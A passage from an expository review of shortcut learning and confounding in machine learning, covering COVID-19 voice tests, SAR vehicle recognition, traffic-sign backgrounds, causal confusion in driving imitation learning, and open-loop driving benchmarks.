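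Infection and symptoms both affected who took part, so the two were more strongly correlated among participants than in the population. Coppock and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between infection and having at least one symptom in their sample. They calculate that the correlation would be 0.15 in a random sample if 2% of people were infected, and 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms.

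That comparison overstates the effect of recruiting by symptoms, because a correlation also depends on how common the infection is. With the same symptom rates but 35% of people infected, as in the study, the correlation would already be about 0.45. The AUC doesn't depend on how common infection is, so it gives a fairer comparison. Asking people whether they had any symptoms would give an AUC of 0.85 in the recruited sample and 0.73 in the random one.

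Most of the distortion concerns people without symptoms. Having no symptoms divides the odds of infection by about 20 in the recruited sample but by only 2.3 in the random sample. A model that learned the recruited sample's figure would miss many asymptomatic infections, which a screening test would be most useful for finding.

### Test sets chosen in advance

The team wrote an analysis plan before running the main analyses. It specified the comparisons and fixed three training sets and five test sets. Such a plan stops researchers from trying many ways of splitting the data and reporting the one that gives the answer they like, but it doesn't remove a confounder.

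They tried three kinds of model on each type of recording. The best overall was a large neural network that had first trained on about two million other audio clips, and it did best on the spoken sentence. These were its AUCs:

| Test set | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 10,177 | 0.846 |
| Places, languages and groups that were rare or absent in training | 11,121 | 0.800 |
| People who joined after 29 November 2021 | 30,824 | 0.818 |
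| Matched | 1,814 | 0.619 (95% interval 0.594–0.644) |
| Matched, joined after 29 November 2021 | 4,196 | 0.621 |

In the matched sets, every infected person had an uninfected counterpart of the same gender and ten-year age band, recruited through the same channel. Both had given the same answers about cough, sore throat, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, asthma and whether they had any symptoms.

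The shortcut still worked in the second and third rows because recruitment had linked symptoms to infection in those groups too. Those tests look demanding, so passing them might falsely reassure a developer, but only matching exposed the shortcut. Coughs did even worse than speech, with an AUC of 0.561 for a single cough in the first matched set, although one might expect them to be the most informative recordings.

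The team also trained the network on matched data, because it might have relied on symptoms only because they were easy to detect, and might find a better signal without them. This made little difference, with an AUC of 0.635 on the first matched set and 0.604 on the later one. However, the matched training set had only 5,198 people, compared with 25,897 in the ordinary one, which may have limited the network's performance.

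### The objection that symptoms are real evidence

COVID-19 causes coughs, so a model that detects a cough is detecting an effect of the disease, and matching on coughs removes that evidence. The hip fracture study had a similar problem when it matched patients on how urgent their X-rays were.

Coppock and colleagues give two reasons for doing it anyway. First, people already know whether they have a cough, and asking them in a questionnaire is simpler than analysing a recording. The researchers were looking for a sign of infection in the voice that people couldn't notice for themselves. Second, symptoms affected who joined the study, so even a symptom that COVID-19 causes would look more informative in these data than it is elsewhere.

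I think these are good reasons for running the matched test, but they limit what it measures.

The 0.619 measures how much the voice reveals beyond the reported symptoms, not how well a voice test would work on the public.

For that, the team built a simulated general population from their test participants. Infected and uninfected people had the same spread of ages and equal numbers of men and women. As before, 65% of infected people had symptoms, and the share among uninfected people varied. The team compared the audio network with a model that used only symptoms and personal details, and with a model that used both:

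| Uninfected people with symptoms | Audio alone | Symptoms alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

Audio alone was worse than symptoms alone in every row. At 20%, it did about as well as the single yes-or-no question about symptoms (AUC 0.73). Audio was also worse on Han and colleagues' data, where it scored 0.68 and symptoms scored 0.79 in a similar simulation.

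Adding audio to symptoms helped a little. The gain of 0.03 in the middle row is far too large to be chance, which does not fit well with the paper's title. However, the description of the simulation mentions balancing age, gender and symptoms but not recruitment channel, so some of the gain could come from other differences between the channels.

A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee a more useful test. Suppose that 2% of people are infected, that each would infect one other person unless isolated, and that isolating someone does as much harm as 0.02 infections. Among 1,000 people, the yes-or-no question flags 13 of the 20 infected and 196 of the 980 uninfected. The net benefit is 13 × 0.98 − 196 × 0.02, equivalent to preventing about 9 infections. If isolation is ten times as harmful, the same test does more harm than good. Coppock and colleagues ran this kind of calculation for their models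 and found that adding audio to symptoms was better in some conditions and worse in others.

They accept that audio could still be useful where nobody can ask about symptoms, or where people have a reason to lie about them.

### What could explain the remaining 0.62

An AUC of 0.62 is low but clearly above chance. It could come from a real change in the voice or from some other difference that remained between the matched groups.

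The participants' records included some of those differences. The matching didn't balance fever, fatigue, headache or loss of smell individually, and it didn't distinguish mild coughs from severe ones. Pigoli and colleagues tested a model that used only the records on a slightly larger matched set. It scored 0.59, almost the same as a simple audio model, which scored 0.60. If the matching had balanced everything in the records, the records-only model should have scored close to 0.5.

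Other differences were not documented. Budd and colleagues note that many participants, especially those from Test and Trace, may have known their result before recording, which could have affected their mood, speech and location. *Evaluating the COVID-19 Identification ResNet (CIdeR)* raises similar concerns about earlier datasets, in which infected people may have been more fearful or have recorded themselves in hospital.

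The study didn't record the type of device either. Before November 2021, the organisers invited infected people from Test and Trace mostly by text message and uninfected people by email. People invited by text probably recorded on a phone, while those invited by email may have used a laptop. At least four-fifths of the pairs in the first matched set came from Test and Trace, so this difference could have affected the results. But from November the organisers sent text messages to uninfected people too, and the AUC on the later matched set was still 0.621, so the type of invitation probably explains little of the remaining signal.

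### Removing people whom a weak model classifies correctly

Coppock and colleagues tried two exploratory methods of searching the recordings for the effects of unrecorded confounders. A supplement to the paper's 2023 preprint, by Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, gives the steps.

The first method uses a model deliberately too simple to detect COVID-19. The reasoning is that if the model still classifies someone correctly, that person's recording probably contains an easier clue, such as background noise.

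1. Describe every recording by 6,373 standard acoustic measurements.
2. Using only the uninfected people, find the main ways in which recordings vary, called principal components. Describe everyone by the first few of these, which should discard most of what is peculiar to infected voices.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict infection from those few numbers.
4. Remove everyone it classifies correctly from the matched test set, and test the main network on the people who remain.
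5. Add another component and repeat.

To find when the simple classifier was no longer too weak, the team tested whether it could tell coughs from laughter, a task they assumed was easier than detecting COVID-19. They set the limit at the number of components where it began to do this well, which was 14 for the spoken sentence.

At that limit, the main network's average recall, the mean of its sensitivity and specificity, had fallen from 0.59 to 0.51 (95% interval 0.47–0.55). Chance is 0.5, so the network was doing essentially no better than guessing.

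Removing people because a model classified them correctly can produce such a fall by itself, so the fall is weaker evidence of confounding than it looks. Suppose the main network classifies 120 of 200 people correctly. A weak model that responds partly to the same cue gets 72 of those 120 right, and 32 of the other 80. The weak model is right only 52% of the time, but removing the 104 people it classified correctly leaves 48 whom the main network gets right and 48 whom it gets wrong. The main network's accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, whether the shared cue is background noise or hoarseness caused by the virus.

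The team's results show this effect. When they used more than 14 components, the network's score fell below 0.5, as they expected, because mostly difficult cases remained. They also tried removing people at random, but that only checks the effect of a smaller test set.

The method therefore depends on the weak model being unable to detect real signs of COVID-19, and the laughter task provides little evidence of that. A classifier could struggle to tell coughs from laughter and still detect a simple change in someone's speech. The second step doesn't rule this out, since uninfected people with colds can be hoarse too.

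### Replacing the recordings of infected people

The second method asks whether the signal survives when no infected voices are left in the test:

1. For each infected person in the matched test set, find the uninfected person whose recording is most similar by the acoustic measurements.
2. Replace the infected person's recording with that one, but keep the label "infected".
3. Test the model again.

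If the model depended on a sound that only infected people make, its AUC should fall to 0.5. The team ran this test on their simple audio model, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55. They attribute the remaining performance above chance to unmeasured confounding, because it came entirely from recordings of uninfected people.

The method can't establish that half of the signal was confounding and half was real. The replacements are chosen to sound like the originals, so if COVID-19 makes people hoarse, many replacements will be hoarse as well. A real effect of the infection would then remain after the swap and count as confounding. The method can also miss a real confounder, because the closest recording may lack the faint hum or echo that identified the original as an infected person's. One uninfected person can also replace several infected people, which makes the 0.55 less certain than the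 number of pairs suggests.

Coppock and colleagues say that the two methods suggest some unmeasured confounding but are inconclusive. That seems right, because the methods can show that a score is open to doubt but cannot distinguish an unrecorded confounder from a real symptom that other illnesses share.

More recent voice research has the same problem. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) tested whether recordings reveal chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Some signal remained after the researchers matched participants on age, but they could not rule out that it came from the microphone, the room or the person running the session. The released data didn't include those details, so they could only check indirectly. For example, the number of recordings per person barely predicted the disease (AUC 0.545), but that doesn't rule out an effect from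 the microphone. They recommend that anyone building such a dataset record and release these details from the start.

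## Vehicle and road sign recognisers that use the background

According to a popular story, the US Army once trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of woods. The network sorted every photograph correctly, including the ones held back for testing, but did no better than chance on a new set. Someone then noticed that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the ones without were taken on a sunny day.

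The neural net tank story is probably untrue. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many versions and found that they differ on almost everything. In some, the tanks appear in sunshine instead of under cloud. In others, the clue is the time of day or a roll of film that a laboratory developed differently. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War. No version leads back to a documented experiment. The story was in print by 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, told it as a "legend".

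The tank story most likely began with a question at a conference. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks. He stood up and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have tested his suggestion. Branwen thinks the talk was about a project that Laveen Kanal and a colleague described in 1964, but this link is a guess. Kanal's group was already using a processing step that removes overall brightness, and he later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The story is not evidence that a network made this mistake, although a failed search can't prove that no such experiment took place.

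Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates the danger, because developers now routinely vary the brightness of training images at random, which makes overall brightness a poor cue. Branwen adds that if biased datasets often ruined real systems, people could cite those systems instead of a legend. The point about brightness is reasonable, but by 2005 researchers had documented a similar problem with military vehicles, including tanks.

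### Ten vehicles and the ground they stood on

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from radar echoes recorded by a moving aircraft or satellite, and it works at night and through cloud. MSTAR, which American defence agencies collected in the 1990s, is the standard dataset for testing vehicle recognition in such images. It shows ten vehicle types, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers and a bulldozer, from all sides. Networks usually train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17° and are tested on images taken at 15°. The best networks identify about 99% of the test vehicles correctly.

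*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that all the images of one vehicle type often share the same background. The sites were all flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the grass affect how it reflects radar. The echoes from the ground, which radar engineers call clutter, can therefore identify the site and with it the vehicle. A change of 2° in the viewing angle leaves the vehicle on the same patch of grass, so the clutter is as useful in the test as in training.

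Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting the background clutter in MSTAR images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, list this clutter among the dataset's major flaws, but note that MSTAR remained the standard benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues trained a network on nothing but ground clutter, and it reached over 40% accuracy, where guessing gives about 10%. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used a more modern network and got 73.3% after blanking out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, which left a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide. A smaller blank square of 64 × 64 pixels gave 74.9%, barely more. If the network had mainly been using something close to the vehicle, such as the edge of its radar shadow,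 the larger square should have lowered accuracy much more.

### Measuring how much a network uses the clutter

A network trained on whole images can lose almost as much accuracy when the ground is hidden as when the vehicle is hidden. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020) trained such a network and then blacked out parts of the test images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 27% without the vehicle and to 33% without the ground clutter.

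The results varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised 70% of the images of the BTR70 personnel carrier from the clutter alone, but only 5% from the vehicle and its shadow without the clutter. It recognised 88% of the bulldozer images from the vehicle alone and none from the clutter alone.

The 33% probably overstates the network's dependence on clutter, because a vehicle on a black background is unlike anything in the training data. When Shaya trained a network on images with everything outside a central square blanked out, it reached 98.5%, so the vehicle and the little ground left around it are enough for a network that has to rely on them. Belloni and colleagues add that some of the signal around a vehicle may be legitimate, since radar waves can bounce between the vehicle and the ground and carry information about the vehicle's shape.

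*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each region of a radar image contributes to a network's score for the right answer. It used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the score is 0 when the image contains only noise, 4 when it shows the vehicle, 2 when it shows the background clutter and 10 when it shows both. Adding the clutter first raises the score by 2, and adding it last raises it by 6, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The vehicle's value is 6 by the same reasoning, so the clutter's share is 40%. The paper did this with three regions (vehicle, shadow and clutter), averaging over every order in which they could be added.

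Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the 50% share had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, and the vehicle's share in that network was only 27%. Another network had a clutter share of 27% and an accuracy of 97.2%, so test accuracy is a poor guide to which region a network relies on. These are shares of a score, so a 50% share doesn't mean that the clutter determined half of the classifications. But in one network, the vehicle's contribution was negative for the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, meaning that revealing the vehicle lowered the score for the right answer on average.

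### Changing the ground

One clue is the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it. In MSTAR this ratio differs between vehicle types and follows the same pattern in the training and test data. A common way to vary training data is to brighten a whole image by a constant factor, but this wouldn't remove the clue because it doesn't change the ratio.

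Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter in each image so that the ratio fell at random within the same narrow range for every vehicle. This reduced the clutter's share, which confirms that the ratio was part of the problem. But the networks with the most parameters still relied on clutter, apparently because rescaling leaves its texture intact.

Peng and colleagues replaced the ground in each test image by cutting out the vehicle and its shadow and putting them on real clutter that the same radar had recorded elsewhere. The accuracy of six ordinary networks fell by 48 to 73 percentage points. Some of the loss could come from unnatural edges where the two images meet. But just making the original ground 3 decibels brighter, about 40% by Li and colleagues' definition of the ratio, lowered accuracy by 35 to 73 points.

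They then retrained the networks with a second copy of every image, in which noise or a blank area replaced the clutter, and penalised them for processing the two copies differently. New ground then lowered accuracy by less than 5 points in every network, and the clutter's share fell from 24–44% to below 10%. Accuracy on the original test images dropped by at most 1.3 points, so the networks had never needed the clutter to perform well. The repair was incomplete, because brighter ground still lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points in three of the six networks. It also requires an outline of every vehicle and shadow in the training images.

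### A newer dataset with more scenes

A more varied dataset might seem a simpler solution. ATRNet-STAR, a recent collection, shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and on images with only that square visible. These were their accuracies:

| What the network could see | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
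|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Using several scenes did not remove the shortcut, since the background alone still gave 63.3% accuracy. The position of the blank square was of little use (5.2%). However, the official test for familiar scenes splits the images at random, so nearly identical views of the same vehicle on the same ground can appear in both training and test sets, which makes the background about as useful as it could be.

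Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so the background did harm there, but it explains only a small part of the collapse. The networks that saw only the square around the vehicle still fell from 94.7% on held-out images from their training scenes to 30.8% in new ones. Some of that fall may come from the ground visible inside the square, since a typical vehicle's bounding box fills only about a third of it. The rest must have other causes, and removing the background would not make these networks reliable.

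Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With only the background visible, it beat the ordinary network by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 points on ATRNet-STAR, while the two did about equally well on whole images. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more, but the background was all it had in this test. Only a test like Peng and colleagues', which swapped the ground, could show whether it also relies on the background more when the vehicle is visible.

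These are all benchmark results, so they don't show how a military system in service behaves. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes the real-world use of deep learning in this field as still limited.

### Traffic signs in town and country

The evidence from road scenes is even further from actual use. The studies below trained or probed research networks on simulated images or public datasets, and none tested software from a vehicle on sale or in service. They concern only recognition, whereas a system that also decides how to drive can learn other shortcuts.

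On real roads, some backgrounds help identify a sign. A sign that warns of deer usually stands in the countryside, and one that warns of children usually stands in a town. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) studied what networks do with such clues. They generated six datasets of German traffic signs with a simulator that *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) had evaluated against real photographs of signs. Each dataset had 82 kinds of sign, with 500 training and 600 test images of each kind.

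In three of the datasets, every sign appeared in its usual surroundings, and in the other three the simulator chose an urban or rural background at random. Each group of three had one dataset in which the camera faced the sign directly, one in which the viewing angle varied moderately, and one in which it varied widely. The researchers trained three standard image networks on each dataset and used two heatmap methods to estimate how much each decision relied on the sign and how much on the background.

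Networks trained with the usual surroundings mostly gave the background more weight, but the difference was small. For one network and the head-on view, the sign's share of the heatmap fell from 0.66 to 0.63. The camera angle had no clear effect. The shape of the signs seemed to matter more. When the researchers trained the same network on triangular signs alone, the sign's share rose from 0.58 to 0.66, presumably because shape no longer helped to tell the signs apart. A network has to compare a sign's edge with whatever lies behind it to see that the sign is triangular, and this can appear in a heatmap as attention to the background. The triangle-only network also had 25 kinds of sign to separate instead of 82, so shape may not be the only reason for the rise.

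Attention to the background is therefore not proof of a shortcut, and here it barely reduced accuracy. Every network scored above 99% on every test. With the head-on view, the network trained on signs in their usual surroundings classified 99.80% of signs on random backgrounds correctly, compared with 99.83% for the same network trained on random backgrounds, a difference of about 15 images in 49,200. When tested on signs in their usual surroundings, the networks trained on such images did slightly but consistently better. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that whether attention to the background is desirable depends on what the system is for, and that developers should find out why it occurs.

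The result could change with harder images. These networks could nearly always recognise the sign itself, so relying on the scenery would have helped them little, and the researchers suggest adding rain, snow, fog and more obstructions. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, show that an object's size can matter a lot. They pasted objects from ImageNet photographs onto backgrounds with the original object erased. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, a standard network recognised 66% of objects on their own backgrounds and 47% on random ones. When it filled a sixteenth, the figures were 39% and 9%. Distant signs also take up few pixels in a camera image, but a system that crops out and enlarges each sign before classifying it would avoid part of this problem.

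### Erasing cars and copying kerbs

Editing the picture is a more direct test than a heatmap, as it was for the ink marks on moles. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty and colleagues (2019) removed chosen objects from photographs and measured how a network's output for the rest of the picture changed. They tested networks that classify whole images and segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, sidewalk, car and so on. The networks depended on cars to recognise sidewalks.

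Cars park beside sidewalks in other cities too, so an external test could miss this shortcut, just as it can miss a reliance on chest drains. The shortcut is dangerous on an empty street, where the network may fail to recognise a sidewalk because there are no cars beside it. However, erasing a car from an image leaves an artificially filled-in area, and a network may react to that as well as to the missing car.

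Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, did the opposite and added pieces of background to a scene. They wanted a test that works on a network whose inner workings are hidden, as when a carmaker buys a component from a supplier. They used A2D2, a public collection of about 41,000 traffic images, and trained a network to say whether a picture contained a car. It was right 97.5% of the time. To find its weaknesses, they took these steps:

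1. Train a second, more transparent network on the same task. It scores small patches of 17 × 17 pixels separately and averages the results, so anyone can see which patches count as evidence of a car.
2. Take the 1% of patches that count most strongly towards "car", and use the dataset's pixel labels to keep only those that contain no part of a car.
3. Choose pictures with such a patch that at least one of the two networks correctly classifies as having no car. Copy the patch to every position on a grid in the same picture.
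4. Show the edited pictures to the first network and count how often it now reports a car.

Many of the patches showed buildings, vegetation or rubbish bins, and one showed a kerb. The researchers had found them without examining the first network's internal workings, but copying them still affected that network significantly.

Some of these patches may not reflect a spurious correlation. A kerb may count as evidence of a car because cars often appear next to kerbs in the data. A row of windows in a building may instead count because it looks like car windows, especially after the researchers shrank the pictures to 100 × 160 pixels. That mistake could happen even if cars and buildings never appeared in the same picture. The researchers also deliberately chose an unusually simple task. A network that must mark where each car is gets more detailed feedback in training than one that only answers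 yes or no, so it might learn fewer such shortcuts.

The method also can't reveal a cue that affects the whole picture, such as the weather in the tank story, because it copies each patch within the same photograph.

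## Driving policies that rely on their own speed and past actions

The road-scene networks in the last section only label what is in a picture. A driving policy also chooses actions, such as how hard to brake, and each action changes its later inputs. Those inputs therefore contain information about the policy's past behaviour, which it can learn to use as a shortcut.

Developers often train such policies by imitation learning. They record an expert driver, usually a human, storing the sensor data and the expert's action at each moment. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the sensor data, much as a classifier learns to predict a diagnosis.

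### A brake light that predicts braking

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a hypothetical car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One policy gets a picture of the road and the dashboard, and another gets the same picture with the dashboard covered. In the recorded drives, the light predicts braking very well because a driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago is usually still braking. But the light is an effect of braking, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on will never start to brake.

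Suppose a log covers 100 seconds at ten frames a second, and the driver brakes five times for three seconds each. A policy that copies the brake light is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it. That is ten frames out of 1,000, so it is 99% accurate. A policy that uses the view of the road but is wrong in 30 scattered frames is 97% accurate.

Researchers call this kind of scoring against a log "open-loop evaluation". In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions determine its next inputs. In this setting, the policy that copies the light starts with the light off and never brakes, even for the five hazards. The less accurate policy brakes for all five, perhaps a moment late.

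This failure is called causal confusion, and it involves a confounder in the strict sense. A pedestrian who stepped out a moment ago caused both the earlier braking that lit the lamp and the driver's braking now.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input in five simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, for example, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies given the previous action predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the policies without the number but still played worse.

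The paper also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on held-out data than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989). But it covered 46% less distance and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though these counts varied widely.

More history can therefore make a policy worse. Past positions reveal past actions, which are easy to extract and predict the next action well in any log. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. But deleting all history would also remove information a driver needs, such as whether the car ahead is slowing down.

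### Finding the real causes by experiment

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to learn a policy for every possible set of causes and then find out which one works. If the input has *n* separate variables, each either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. The method has four steps:

1. For each training example, pick a random set of variables and set the rest to zero. Train a single network to predict the expert's action from what remains, and also give it the list of variables picked, so that it learns a policy for every set.
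2. Pick a set, let its policy play one episode, and record the total reward.
3. Use linear regression to estimate how much each variable adds to the reward or takes away from it.
4. Pick another set, favouring variables with high estimates, and repeat. At the end, keep the set that the regression rates highest.

The regression makes the search manageable because it needs only one weight per variable. For Pong, the researchers compressed each screen into 30 variables, which can form about a billion different sets. Another version of the method uses an expert instead of the reward, and asks the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

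On the two simplest tasks, driving a weak car up a hill and making a robot hop, the reward version found the correct variables within tens of episodes. It also improved play in all three video games, and in two of them it matched policies trained without the misleading number. The expert version helped on the simple tasks but not in the games.

The log alone was not enough to identify the causes. In the hill task, once the previous state and action are known, the two real causes add almost no information about the expert's next action (0.013 and 0.019 bits), and the misleading variable adds slightly more (0.027 bits). A standard method for finding causes in recorded data would have rejected all three variables as causes.

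Applying this method to a real car would be difficult. Some of the policies being tried may never brake, so the trials need a good simulator. The method also needs variables that separate causes from distractions, which camera images don't provide. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their solution only in simplified settings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) need neither the expert nor the reward because they vary only the starting state, but they tested this approach on only two simple control tasks.

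### Hiding the past during training

A cruder approach is to hide the suspicious input some of the time. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a policy that the self-driving car company Waymo trained on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of driving. Its input was a drawing of the scene from above, with a trail showing up to eight seconds of the car's past positions. The researchers warn that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing, and so never stop when it drives itself. They therefore removed the trail, except for the current position, from half of the training examples.

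It's unclear how much this helped, because all five versions of the policy in the paper used it. When de Haan and colleagues tried a similar method of randomly hiding inputs, it helped on both simple tasks but in only one of the three games.

Hiding the trail also doesn't teach a policy to recover from its own errors, and experts rarely need to demonstrate recovery. Bansal and colleagues created artificial examples of it by moving the car up to half a metre along each axis, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and drawing a smooth path back to the original route. They trained the final version of the policy on these examples and added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In 20 simulated tests that began off course, this version always recovered, while the basic version never did. But the basic version made smaller errors on 10,000 recorded examples, so it would have scored better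 in an open-loop test even though it drove worse.

They also tested directly what made the final version stop by comparing its behaviour with and without the stop sign in 20 simulated scenarios. It behaved correctly in all of them.

### Cars that stop and never start again

A car's current speed also reflects its earlier actions. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the log has ten frames a second. The driver presses the accelerator only in the last of the 300 frames, so a policy that never accelerates from zero speed matches the driver in 299 of them, even though it would never leave the light.

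Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem. They trained policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, to imitate a program with full knowledge of the scene. The policies received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The researchers attributed a failure to inertia when the car did not reach its goal in time and had not used the accelerator for at least the last eight seconds.

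The share of drives that failed this way rose as the training data grew from 2 hours to 100. Most of the best overall results came from training on only 10 hours. Codevilla and colleagues explain that extra driving data mostly repeats common behaviour, so the number of rare, informative moments grows more slowly than the dataset.

Removing the speed isn't a good solution, because a single image doesn't show whether the car needs to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. Instead, they trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choosing an action. This encourages it to use visual evidence about speed, such as free space and traffic lights. These are the shares of drives that reached their goal without a crash:

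| Traffic | Familiar town, without / with speed prediction | New town and weather, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% / 97% | 66% / 90% |
| Regular | 72% / 83% | 54% / 56% |
| Dense | 28% / 42% | 13% / 24% |

The gain on empty streets in the new town is the most convincing. In dense traffic, retraining the same network with a different random seed could greatly change the success rate. Some cars still got stuck even with speed prediction.

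### Planning a route without cameras

Many researchers have compared driving systems by their open-loop scores on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Each system predicts where the car will go over the next three seconds, and the main score is the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human drove. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that the car is driving straight in 73.9% of the data.

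"Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?" compares UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based systems, with Ego-MLP, a small network trained without camera input. Ego-MLP receives only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle and a driving command. The paper also adds a measure of how often a predicted path hits the edge of the road.

| Planner | Distance error | Collisions | Hits road edge |
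|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Same VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

Ego-MLP had the lowest distance error of these. Blanking VAD's images left it unable to detect other road users but added only 9 cm to its distance error. Li and colleagues conclude that planning remained largely unaffected. I think that understates the damage, because collisions rose by almost two-thirds and contact with the road edge by half. The cameras contributed to safety, but distance error, the main score, barely reflected this.

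Changing the speed reading had a much larger effect. Halving it raised the distance error to 3.19 m. Some sensitivity is reasonable, since any planner needs the car's speed to predict where it will be in three seconds, but it is worrying that the images did so little to correct a false reading.

The averages can also get worse when a system perceives more. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to also recognise the road layout, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. The overall rate got worse because turns made up only 13% of the test scenes.

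The benchmark is still in use. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares systems by their distance errors and collision rates on nuScenes. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) calls the gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance well known.

### Steering towards the next target point

Driving policies can also score well in closed-loop tests by using shortcuts, although these tests expose steering errors that open-loop scoring understates. A car that heads one degree off course at 10 metres per second drifts about 17 cm sideways every second. In open-loop scoring, each prediction starts from the human driver's position, so the error after three seconds is only half a metre. In closed-loop driving, each prediction starts from wherever the car has drifted. After ten seconds the car is 1.7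 m off course, about half a lane, and in a position that the training data may never have shown.

Policies trained only on good driving should therefore struggle on long routes, but the leading ones in CARLA followed their routes well. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, traced this to the target points the policies received, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 m apart on average. Because the expert always drives through these points, the policies had learned to steer straight at the next one, which corrected any drift.

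When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the target points with plain commands such as "turn right", the average share of the route completed fell from 84% to 56%. The car left its route 0.86 times per kilometre, whereas it had never done so with target points. When they forced cars out of their lane, the policies with target points planned a path towards the nearest one.

The shortcut is dangerous when the next target point is far away, for example beyond a bend. In such cases, two leading policies cut the corner and drove into the oncoming lane. The target point is legitimate route information, but a straight line to it doesn't always follow the road. The shortcut also depends on accurate maps and positioning, which the simulator provides but a real city may not.

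Jaeger and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the part of the network that summarises the scene so that it kept information about where things are. Collisions with fixed objects such as poles fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera, to show the policy how to recover, cut them further to 0.10.

### Vision-language models that ignore the images

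Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, partly because they can explain their decisions. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 such models questions about driving scenes and found that the models scored about as well without the images. In the source dataset, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next move. The researchers rebalanced the answers for their own benchmark, but it still tests question answering rather than driving.

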